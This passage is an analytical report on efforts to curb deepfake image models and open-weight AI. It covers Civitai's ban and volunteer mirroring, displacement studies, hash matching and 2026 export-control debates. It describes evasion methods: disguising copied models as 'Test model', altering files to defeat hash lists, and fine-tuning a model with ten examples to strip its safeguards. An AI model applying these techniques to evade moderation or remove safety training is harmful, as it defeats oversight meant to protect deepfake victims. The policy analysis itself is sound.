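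Civitai banned sexual images of real people from its pages but allowed models that could produce them elsewhere. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used the site's own data to count 33,804 adapters flagged as depicting real people in January 2025, or 15% of all adapters on the site. The two counts used different labels but closely agree, which suggests that both are roughly right.

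Hawkins and colleagues identified 2,804 accounts that had uploaded at least one deepfake model. About half had uploaded only one, although a single account had uploaded 975. Downloads were spread across many models, with the 100 most popular accounting for about 1.4 million, or 9.6% of the total. The others averaged about 390 each.

Making a new adapter was also fairly easy. Some makers said they needed only 20 pictures, and one tutorial claimed it took 15 minutes on a good home computer. Deleting an adapter therefore hinders people who want to use it, but a determined person can make a replacement.

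### Civitai changes its rules

On 23 April 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and material about self-harm, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also made content featuring real people harder to find and stopped users from earning money from it. These changes did not satisfy the card processor, which cut Civitai off. The site stopped taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

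The day before, Civitai had announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, including inoffensive ones. An unofficial copy of the announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), attributes this to a requirement from specialist payment companies with which Civitai was negotiating. Civitai had to complete the removal that week. Civitai also blamed new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

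Uploaders could still reach their own files for a short time after the announcement. Other users had begun organising an archive on Discord earlier in May, when it became clear that Civitai would have to change its rules, and they worked much faster once the ban was official. Members shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Deleting everything without notice would have given the group less time, but people who had uploaded harmless models might have lost their work. Civitai had already warned everyone in its April rules that more restrictions could follow.

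### One copy for every ten deletions

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wagner and Cetinic had counted 33,804 in January. Makers uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024, and four more months at that rate would bring the total to about 43,000. Faster growth or a different counting method may explain the remaining difference.

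Wagner and Cetinic gave 404 Media's reporter a list of the deleted models. The reporter looked them up in the volunteers' index and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face.

5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

More than 10% of the models may have survived the ban, because the reporter could find only copies that the volunteers had listed. The volunteers were still adding more, and nobody counted the copies on private computers, in closed chat groups or on other sites. The share could also be lower than 10%, because Civitai may have deleted far more than 50,000 models.

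The surviving tenth could also have met more than a tenth of the demand. Suppose the volunteers saved all of the 100 most popular models and chose the others at random. If downloads followed the pattern that Hawkins and colleagues found, the copies would account for just under a fifth of past downloads. The share would be higher if they worked down the list from the most popular model, but their program copied models in batches, which makes careful selection less likely. No one appears to have published download figures for the 5,000 copies, so it is unclear how popular they were.

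The copies were certainly harder to find. The volunteers gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about the separate index, which listed the models under their original names. If the copies could meet a fifth of past demand, and one former user in five learned of the index (an invented figure), downloads would fall to about 4% of their previous level. The volunteers' Discord group had hundreds of members, far fewer than had used the models on Civitai, though some people presumably used the index without joining.

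The ban also prevented people from uploading new deepfake models to Civitai, which may matter more in the long run than removing the old ones. At December's rate, makers would have added nearly 29,000 in the following year. Some probably published their work elsewhere, shared it privately or stopped. Nobody has measured how many did each, and a count of re-uploaded files leaves out the models that people would have made if the site had still accepted them.

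### Copies on eight hosts

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made a much broader count in *Monet*, searching eight hosts for image models whose makers advertised a use that at least one major host bans or restricts. They found 23,947 up to May 2026. About 76% were for sexual content and 38% appeared to infringe intellectual property, for example by copying a cartoon character. Many fell into both groups. Only 935 were for imitating real people, so most had nothing to do with deepfakes.

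The researchers searched for 99 terms and had GPT-5 classify the results based on each model's description. They checked 500 cases by hand and found that about 88% of GPT-5's labels were correct. It sometimes mistook a warning against misuse for an advertisement, and it often missed disguised names of real people. The true number of harmful models is probably larger, because the search could not find one named "Test model" with no description.

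This also limits any comparison between the 935 models of real people and the 50,000 that Civitai had deleted a year earlier. Openly advertised deepfake models seem to have become much scarcer on the large hosts, as expected after Civitai's ban. But some of the apparent fall must be due to the narrower search, which would miss the disguised copies on Hugging Face.

According to the paper, 40.76% of the models, or 9,760, were mirrored across hosts. Wang and colleagues counted each version and each copy separately, so this is the share of entries that were copies, not the share of models that had been copied. One site, an archive that mostly lists files stored elsewhere, supplied 8,318 of the 9,760, and everything on it is a copy by definition. On the other seven hosts, 1,442 of 15,629 entries, about 9%, were labeled as copies. The hosts themselves did much of this copying to enlarge their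 collections, often while the original was still available.

Some makers did not want their models copied. Four of them added politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of their models, only 12 in total, so that a copy on a strictly moderated site might trigger that site's censorship.

The archive is the best evidence that models can remain available after a ban. Of its 8,318 entries, 997 had originally been on Civitai and were no longer there, but people could still get them through the archive. These models make up 12% of the archive's entries and 4% of all the models in the study. The percentages are little help in estimating how often banned models survive, because the researchers began with the archive and looked for missing originals. Calculating a survival rate would require starting with a list of banned models and looking for copies, as 404 Media's reporter did. The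 997 survivors would be half of the banned models if Civitai had removed 2,000, but 2% if it had removed 50,000.

The archive stored many of its files on Hugging Face, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files to just 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections that held these files had an empty description or none at all, so moderators who relied on user complaints would have had little information to act on. A large host could feasibly close 424 accounts, but two of the collections held the same 9,982 files, so removing one would have left the files available in the other.

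### Whether the makers moved

The archive gained an unusually large number of entries in April 2025. It held almost 62% of the study's harmful models dating from that month, and 79% of these had arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where makers chose to publish.

The makers probably did not move to the archive, although the timing does suggest a connection. If thousands of people had each decided to leave Civitai, their uploads should have arrived over days or weeks. The number of new harmful models on Civitai should also have fallen, but it hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. All the archive's entries were copies of models on other sites, so one person with a suitable program could have imported the whole batch in a day, either because of the new rules or because the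 archive was just getting started. The paper does not give the archive's start date, which would help to decide between these explanations.

The steady number of uploads could hide a real change. The researchers' data run to the end of May 2026, so models that Civitai deleted before they collected the data may be missing from both months. The totals would be misleading if Civitai had deleted more models from one month than from the other. Still, the figures don't show makers abandoning the site.

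Copying a model to an archive in a bulk import can keep it available just as well as its maker moving to another site. But a maker who moves also publishes later work on the new site, which an archive won't have unless somebody copies it. If the makers stay on Civitai and obey its new rules, fewer new models of the banned kinds should appear, while the archive preserves the old ones.

### How a synthetic control works

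Studies of model files can count copies but rarely show how people's behaviour changed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tried to measure this for deepfake pornography with a method called synthetic control. (Horta Ribeiro had earlier led the study of the two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites.)

The method estimates what would have happened without the restriction. Researchers take a group affected by the restriction and several similar groups that it should not have affected. They weight the comparison groups so that their weighted average follows the affected group as closely as possible before the restriction. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The researchers then apply the same weights to the comparison groups' activity after the restriction to predict the affected group's activity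 without it.

predicted activity = (*w*₁ × group 1) + (*w*₂ × group 2) + …

gap = actual activity − predicted activity

In an invented example, a deepfake forum has 100 posts a week before a ban, and two other pornographic forums have 80 and 140. An average that gives the first of these a weight of two-thirds and the second one-third also equals 100. After the ban, the other forums rise to 90 and 150, so the weighted average predicts 110 posts for the deepfake forum had there been no ban. If the forum has 160, the estimated effect of the ban is 50 extra posts a week. A before-and-after comparison would give 60, because it would include the 10 posts of growth that the other forums shared. A real study fits the weights to many weeks of data, so that the prediction matches the forum's rises and falls as well as its average.

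To see whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for every comparison group, as if the event had affected that group instead. They rank the groups by how much worse the predictions became after the event. If the deepfake forum ranks first of 27, the probability that it did so by chance is 1 in 27, or 0.037. With ten groups, this probability cannot fall below 0.1, however large the gap.

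### After the Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, saying that an essential service provider had permanently cut it off. The provider may have been reacting to the Act, but nobody has confirmed this. The site had opened about seven years earlier, a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes, a forum for the same kind of material.

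Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event and followed three other sites for 23 weeks. They identified one as the message board 4chan, but called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. On each site, they compared the sections most likely to contain deepfakes with sections for other kinds of pornography.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | Probability by chance |
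|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
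| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

No section showed a clear fall, and three showed a marked rise. Website A had about 17,000 extra posts over 23 weeks. The researchers conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity to other sites without reducing it.

Website A has the most relevant data, because its rules limit the section to deepfakes and nearly every post contains pictures, videos or links to them. But its activity began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote and seven before MrDeepfakes closed. The researchers repeated the analysis with a starting date of 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This confirms that the rise was real and had started by then, but it does not show that the later events caused it. Users may have anticipated the American law, as the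 researchers suggest, but few could have known that MrDeepfakes would lose a service provider.

A more ordinary explanation is that AI image tools were improving. The comparison sections were for other kinds of pornography, which better deepfake tools would have affected much less. The method can adjust only for growth that all the sections shared, so a steady increase in people making deepfakes would appear as a gap even if Congress had done nothing.

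This problem is even greater on Website B. Its "AI-generated" section includes pictures of people who do not exist, so the extra 103 posts a week may not all be deepfakes. The "fakes" section, which is specifically for pictures altered to look like someone else, grew about as much as predicted. Users can also choose their own labels, and some may have started to call a fake picture "AI-generated" after hearing about the new law, which would shift posts from one section to another.

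The main difficulty with the 4chan data is that the site was offline from 14 to 25 April, returning three days before the vote. All its sections went down together, so comparing sections should remove some of the effect, but people waiting to post requests may have returned faster than people who browsed other sections. Activity did not recover until about 19 May. The requests section then stayed above its predicted level, which an 11-day outage cannot easily explain.

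The gap of 3,294 posts on 4chan includes replies as well as opening posts. The section averaged about 12 posts per thread during the study, and the researchers judged that 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for fake sexual images of someone. If the extra threads were typical, the gap represents about 240 extra requests a week. Most of the requests in the sample seemed to concern private individuals rather than celebrities. Posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

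The Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes came a week apart, so no study of weekly totals could separate their effects. Civitai also introduced new rules in April, five days before the vote, and banned models of real people 17 days after MrDeepfakes closed. Someone who could no longer download a model from Civitai might have asked a stranger on 4chan to make the picture instead. The increases could be a response to any or all of these events.

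### Displacement or backfire

The increases elsewhere appear too large to come only from users moving from MrDeepfakes. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had no weekly figures for the site, but they cite a total of 48,734 posts by 1,880 contributors over its seven years. That is an average of about 134 posts a week, less than a fifth of the increase on Website A alone. Website A also had 111 more newly active contributors a week than predicted, or about 2,600 over 23 weeks, although this can count the same person twice if they were inactive for two months in between.

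Displaced contributors therefore cannot account for most of the rise, unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier than its average by 2025 or its former viewers had started to post. A long video on one site might also correspond to many separate pictures on another. The rest of the increase may have occurred because more people were making deepfakes anyway, which fits the early start on Website A. Alternatively, the Act and the closure may have backfired because news about them attracted new people.

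The study cannot show whether the restrictions backfired overall, because it covers only three sites and counts posts rather than viewers. MrDeepfakes was well known and easy to find, so many casual visitors may have stopped looking when it closed, while the most active users posted more elsewhere. The number of posts could then rise even as the audience shrank. The researchers think demand grew beyond what they measured, but post counts cannot confirm that.

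Displacement still seems likely because it has followed similar closures. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study of two large sites for sex advertisements that closed in 2018, two weeks after Congress passed a law against sex trafficking. Within months, advertising and visits had increased on sites outside American jurisdiction. MrDeepfakes itself appeared within a week of Reddit's ban on r/deepfakes. It specialised in the same material and lasted for years, though nobody knows how large r/deepfakes would have become if Reddit had left it open.

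The harm also depends on which sites people go to. Website A appears to ignore removal requests, and the researchers found no sign that any of the three sites removed deepfakes during the study. The results therefore describe what happened after a law was announced and one site closed. They cannot show what would happen if the authorities enforced the law against the other sites too.

Civitai's ban looks more successful than the deepfake site's closure, but its effect was measured in model files and the closure's in posts. A single file can produce any number of pictures, so the ban may have made deepfake models much harder to obtain while the number of deepfake pictures kept growing, because people still had their old models or knew someone who did.

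The volunteers who copied Civitai's models would have had little reason to build an archive without the ban. Some may have acted out of reactance, but the archive needed only a few hundred people who wanted to save the files before the deadline. Their work made the ban less effective, but the ban did not backfire, because the models were still harder to find than they had been on Civitai. The archive could still have a gateway effect like the one Hobbs and Roberts found after China blocked Instagram. Someone who goes there for one deleted model will find many others, on a site that publishes no rules about content.

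### Removing files by their fingerprints

The British piracy studies found that blocking many sites worked better than blocking one. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for models, in which hosts would tell one another what they had removed and share the files' hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, but changing the contents even slightly produces a completely different one.

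The list that 404 Media's reporter used included the hash of each deleted model, so Hugging Face could in principle have compared it with its own files and found any models that volunteers had disguised only by name, such as "Test model". A host can also check hashes at upload, before anyone else has downloaded the file. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. This is the company's own figure, and the page does not describe how it recognised the models, but it suggests that a host can stop some material at upload.

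Anyone can evade hash matching by changing a file slightly, which gives it a new hash. Suppose the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face were all exact, and the site removed every match. If one uploader in ten then altered the files and tried again, about 500 would return, or 1% of the models that Civitai had deleted. But the volunteers already had a program for uploading models in batches. If somebody added a step that altered each file, all 5,000 could return with no extra effort from the people using it. Hash matching would therefore work better against people who repost a file casually than against an organised archive.

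A shared list would also affect only the hosts that agreed to use it. The archive in Wang and colleagues' study depends partly on files stored by hosts that have rules, and 2,099 of its entries linked to copies on Hugging Face. Removing those copies would make some models unavailable, but many of the entries also linked to other sites. The list would also have to cover companies that run models for their customers, who do not need the files themselves. The researchers found 3,930 of the harmful models available through two such services.

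The hosts would first have to agree on what belongs on the list. Civitai banned all models of real people, even for harmless uses. Hugging Face bans sexual content made without the consent of the person shown, but 404 Media found no rule there that explicitly forbids a model of a real person. Hawkins and colleagues, however, thought such models probably broke its policy. Two of the models that volunteers saved depicted Vladimir Putin, which people might well want to use for satire. A host that automatically accepted Civitai's decisions would delete them.

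Errors would spread in the same way. In Wang and colleagues' check, about 12% of GPT-5's labels were wrong. If hosts built a shared list from similar labels without human review, it could include thousands of models that had broken no rule, and every participating site would remove them at once. A list of only human-checked files would be smaller and grow more slowly, but the maker of a model listed by mistake would have someone to appeal to.

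## 2026: governments consider restricting open weights

A government can forbid developers to publish a model, while a hosting site can only delete it from its own pages. In 2026 American and Chinese officials both considered limits on open-weight models. By early December neither country appeared to have banned such models, though China had begun requiring companies to register some transfers of AI technology abroad.

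### The exemption for published weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that limited exports of AI chips and of the weights of models above a certain size. The rule excluded open-weight models, according to *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*, a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. An export licence controls who receives something, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. But the exemption meant that a developer who would have needed a licence to send a large closed model's weights to one foreign customer could have published the same weights worldwide without one.

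*The Open Weight Paradox*, another LessWrong post, says that law firms and policy analysts had been pointing out this loophole since January 2025 but that no one had found a clearly workable solution. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so there is no record of how it would have worked.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

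The next American control applied to closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department was concerned about cyber risk, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. NCUSCR's *Open or Closed* describes the order as the first export control on a frontier model itself, rather than on the chips it runs on.

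The order was in force for at most 24 days. A weekly trade bulletin from a Shenzhen government agency, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed its withdrawal on 6 July. The order shows how much more control a government has over a hosted model than over one with open weights. One letter to Anthropic was enough to cut off every customer's access to Fable 5, which no government could have done if the company had published the weights.

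Some people argue that restrictions like this push users towards open models, particularly Chinese ones. The Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. R Street reports that the model came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price, and that Z.AI's founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". But Z.AI must have trained the model before the order, so the order could at most have affected the release date.

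Use of open models was growing. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Chinese open-weight models processed less than 2% of the text on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% of the text handled by its top models in 2026. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, measured by the amount of text, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. These figures can't show what happened in June, and the growth had started long before the order, since Chinese open models had already overtaken American ones by the summer of 2025.

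The suspension was sudden, worldwide and soon reversed, which should make its effects unusually easy to study. If it sent people to open models, use of those models should have jumped around 12 June and partly fallen back once Fable 5 returned. No one appears to have published an analysis of this. Many customers probably switched to another closed model, since the order covered only two of Anthropic's models and none of its competitors'.

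### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that publish such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

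Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) lists Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI among the other signatories, and PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* puts the total at 77. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. The comparison is a good argument about the benefits of openness but a weaker one about risk, because most users of open-source software want a fix for a dangerous flaw, while someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer version.

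Anthropic did not sign. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were worried about the safety of open weights. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones.

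On 27 July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He proposed keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping developers from copying other companies' models on an industrial scale, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He was particularly worried about biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence took years. He thought testing before release should settle such questions.

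How much this differs from a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails the test. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to retrain it or keep the weights private. The test would therefore probably block more open releases than closed ones. Amodei's supporters can argue that open release is riskier for a model with dangerous capabilities, though critics can object that the result would favour companies like his.

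### What Congress was considering

By early December 2026, the United States did not appear to have a general federal ban on publishing or downloading open weights. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing, under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

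The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November, would make such reviews compulsory. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine certain models before release and generally follow its recommendations. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. For a model that passed, the Act would work much like a short staged release. The Act would be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer that published its weights abroad.

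Other proposals would limit who can use Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on them. In November, the chairmen of two House committees called for a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These measures could reduce spying or dependence on China, but they would hardly affect misuse, because criminals and hobbyists could still download the models.

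In September Congress was also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that a software trade group asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open weights. By then the Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects them to press for rules on the safety of frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

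### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Six would be prohibited exports and 17 would need a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the prohibited group includes certain tools for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of these conditions:

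- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export

The ranking matters because a strong model can fall well below the other two thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. If a hypothetical model uses 100 billion parameters per token and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens, the total is

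6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵

That is less than a fifth of the threshold. The developer would still need a licence if the model ranked in the top ten. But rankings change within months, and a model that fell to eleventh place would no longer need one, so for some models the rule would only impose a delay. The rule could also fail to cover a dangerous model if ten others ranked higher.

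The draft is less strict about open weights than the thresholds suggest. The law firm Akin and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describe how it would apply to different ways of making a restricted model available abroad.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, website or app | No licence needed |
| Offers a light version that runs on users' devices | No licence needed |
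| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence may be available |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | Ordinary licence needed |
| Has already published the weights | Exempt |

China would therefore leave hosted access alone, whereas the American order against Fable 5 had restricted it. The commerce ministry told the *South China Morning Post* that it would clear open-source releases as soon as companies filed the paperwork. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports a reply from Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said that the practical effect was unclear and that the rules could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. In the newspaper column *No, China isn’t killing its open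 AI (yet)*, Thorbecke argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

One part took effect immediately, so since 16 October exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies before making them. Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts licensing weights to foreign users as such a transfer, but Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled. Registration alone doesn't stop a release, but it gives the government advance notice.

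The public consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

Chinese companies had already changed some of their releases. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot made their new models less capable of carrying out cyberattacks. The draft may have encouraged these changes, but it can't be the only cause. Z.AI had carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft, and Alibaba earns more from a model if customers have to pay to use it on Alibaba's servers.

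Removing a capability has a different effect from withholding a model. Everyone can still download Tencent's model, so people have little reason to mirror it. An uncensored version would not automatically gain capabilities the original never learned, although someone with the right data could try to teach it. Xiaojian Li, who founded an AI safety company, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive cyber material out of the training data was a good compromise but could not eliminate the risk.

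### Whether one country's models replace another's

American companies already treat Chinese open models as substitutes for American closed ones. The House investigation examined three of these companies. Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere had built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Uren, the companies told investigators that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models could cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text.

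None of these companies said it had switched because of a restriction, but their reasons suggest how they would respond to one. If Washington banned Chinese models, companies could use American closed models, but many would have to pay more and give up some control. The investigators concluded that the United States lacked open models that matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. If Beijing stopped new releases instead, companies could keep using the weights they had already downloaded. They would notice little at first, but their models would gradually fall behind.

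If one model is withheld, people who want to misuse it may find another that is good enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biological knowledge that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The open-weight model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Withholding any one of the open models would have made little difference to someone seeking that knowledge, but withholding all of them could have mattered more, because the developer of a closed model can refuse requests and ban users.

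The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent tests. If a government persuaded its developers to keep a new capability closed, an open model from elsewhere might offer a similar one within a year. The estimate is an average across many tests, and the gap may be wider for a rare and dangerous skill that developers deliberately leave out of open models.

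The United States has been trying for longer to hold back a competitor by limiting chip exports. The Lawfare article argues that three years of increasingly strict controls failed to secure a lasting American lead and may even have helped China catch up. An article in Just Security argues more mildly that export controls can delay a competitor but no longer determine who leads in AI. A narrowing American lead does not prove that the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner with more chips. There is no comparable country without controls to test this against.

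### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, as LLaVA's makers did with GPT-4. The developer needs only an account with the company that hosts the stronger model. If the developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can download some of the abilities that the hosting company had tried to keep on its servers.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE. The House report added that federal investigators had found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. If the accusation against Moonshot is correct, Anthropic's decision not to publish its weights delayed the spread of some of its models' abilities by a matter of months. But no public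 evidence shows how much of K3's performance came from distillation. Moonshot also had to build a very large model of its own, which most people who can buy an Anthropic account could not do.

Distillation weakens any restriction that leaves hosted access open. Under China's draft, a foreign company could pay to use a restricted Chinese model and train its own on the answers. Developers can make this harder by closing suspicious accounts or limiting how many questions each customer asks, but ordinary business customers also send huge numbers of requests. The order against Fable 5 briefly prevented this by cutting off all users' access to the model.

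### The argument that restriction displaces risk

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (unrelated to the LessWrong post with almost the same title), Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights without offering an alternative may move the risk instead of reducing it. Gomes starts from the shortage of computing power outside a few countries. Only 39 countries have public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the specialised chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large clusters of these chips, and China has about 15%. For most other countries, a downloaded model is one of the few ways to use advanced AI without sending their data to a foreign company.

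If governments take this option away, Gomes expects some people to use unauthorised tools and others to depend more on foreign clouds or turn to suppliers outside Western regulation. Activity that somebody can now partly monitor would move to places where almost nobody can. Gomes thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more of it visible, but prefers letting people share weights widely and building checks into the chips that run them.

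The evidence for displacement comes mostly from other kinds of restriction. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade bans, but not how many obey them, so they can't establish that the bans failed to reduce overall use. A model file is much easier to smuggle than a shipment of chips, which makes the comparison more convincing for weights that are already public than for unreleased ones.

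Gomes also argues that restricting weights does not address the main technical problem, that people can easily retrain a model to ignore its safeguards. Researchers did this even to a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own retraining service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. But OpenAI could inspect the examples, close the account or delete the altered model, whereas a developer has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer.

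The chip shortage that Gomes describes also supports the opposite conclusion. If very few companies can train a frontier model, a government that wants to stop its first release has to deal with only those companies until one of them publishes the weights, and then with everyone who downloads them. The *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* paper notes that British and American government bodies have recognised limits on releasing frontier weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, but that governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to impose such limits.

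The effect of restrictions depends on how many capable developers remain free to publish and how likely each is to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers can train a model with a certain dangerous capability, and each has a 10% chance of publishing its weights in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If governments can stop four of them, the chance falls to 10%. But if the fifth is determined to publish, stopping the other four can at most delay publication. If cheaper training raises the number of capable developers from five to 20, the chance without restrictions rises to 88%.

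Coverage therefore matters here as it did for the British piracy blocks, and in 2026 the main developers were split between two rival countries. Gomes cites DeepSeek's R1 as a strong open model that a Chinese company built despite American limits on chips. The case for restricting first releases is strongest while only a handful of the largest models have a capability. It is much weaker for small models, which many organisations can train and people can run on ordinary computers.

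### Where controls can work, and the free speech objection

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Governments can limit chips before anyone trains a model and require reviews before its release.

Governments may also be able to restrict open models after publication, through cloud companies. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 4 terabytes, or 1 terabyte at the lower precision that let people run LLaMA on laptops. Hardly anyone can run that at home, so most users of the largest open models have to rent computers or pay a company to run the model for them. Governments could require those companies to refuse to run certain models or to check who is using them. Foreign cloud companies could still accept the customers they turned away, and the rules would not affect models that fit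 on a laptop.

In the United States, a licensing system might also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. If weights count as speech, requiring a developer to get permission before publishing them is a form of prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In other licensing cases, these protections have included clear criteria, quick decisions and the right to go to court.

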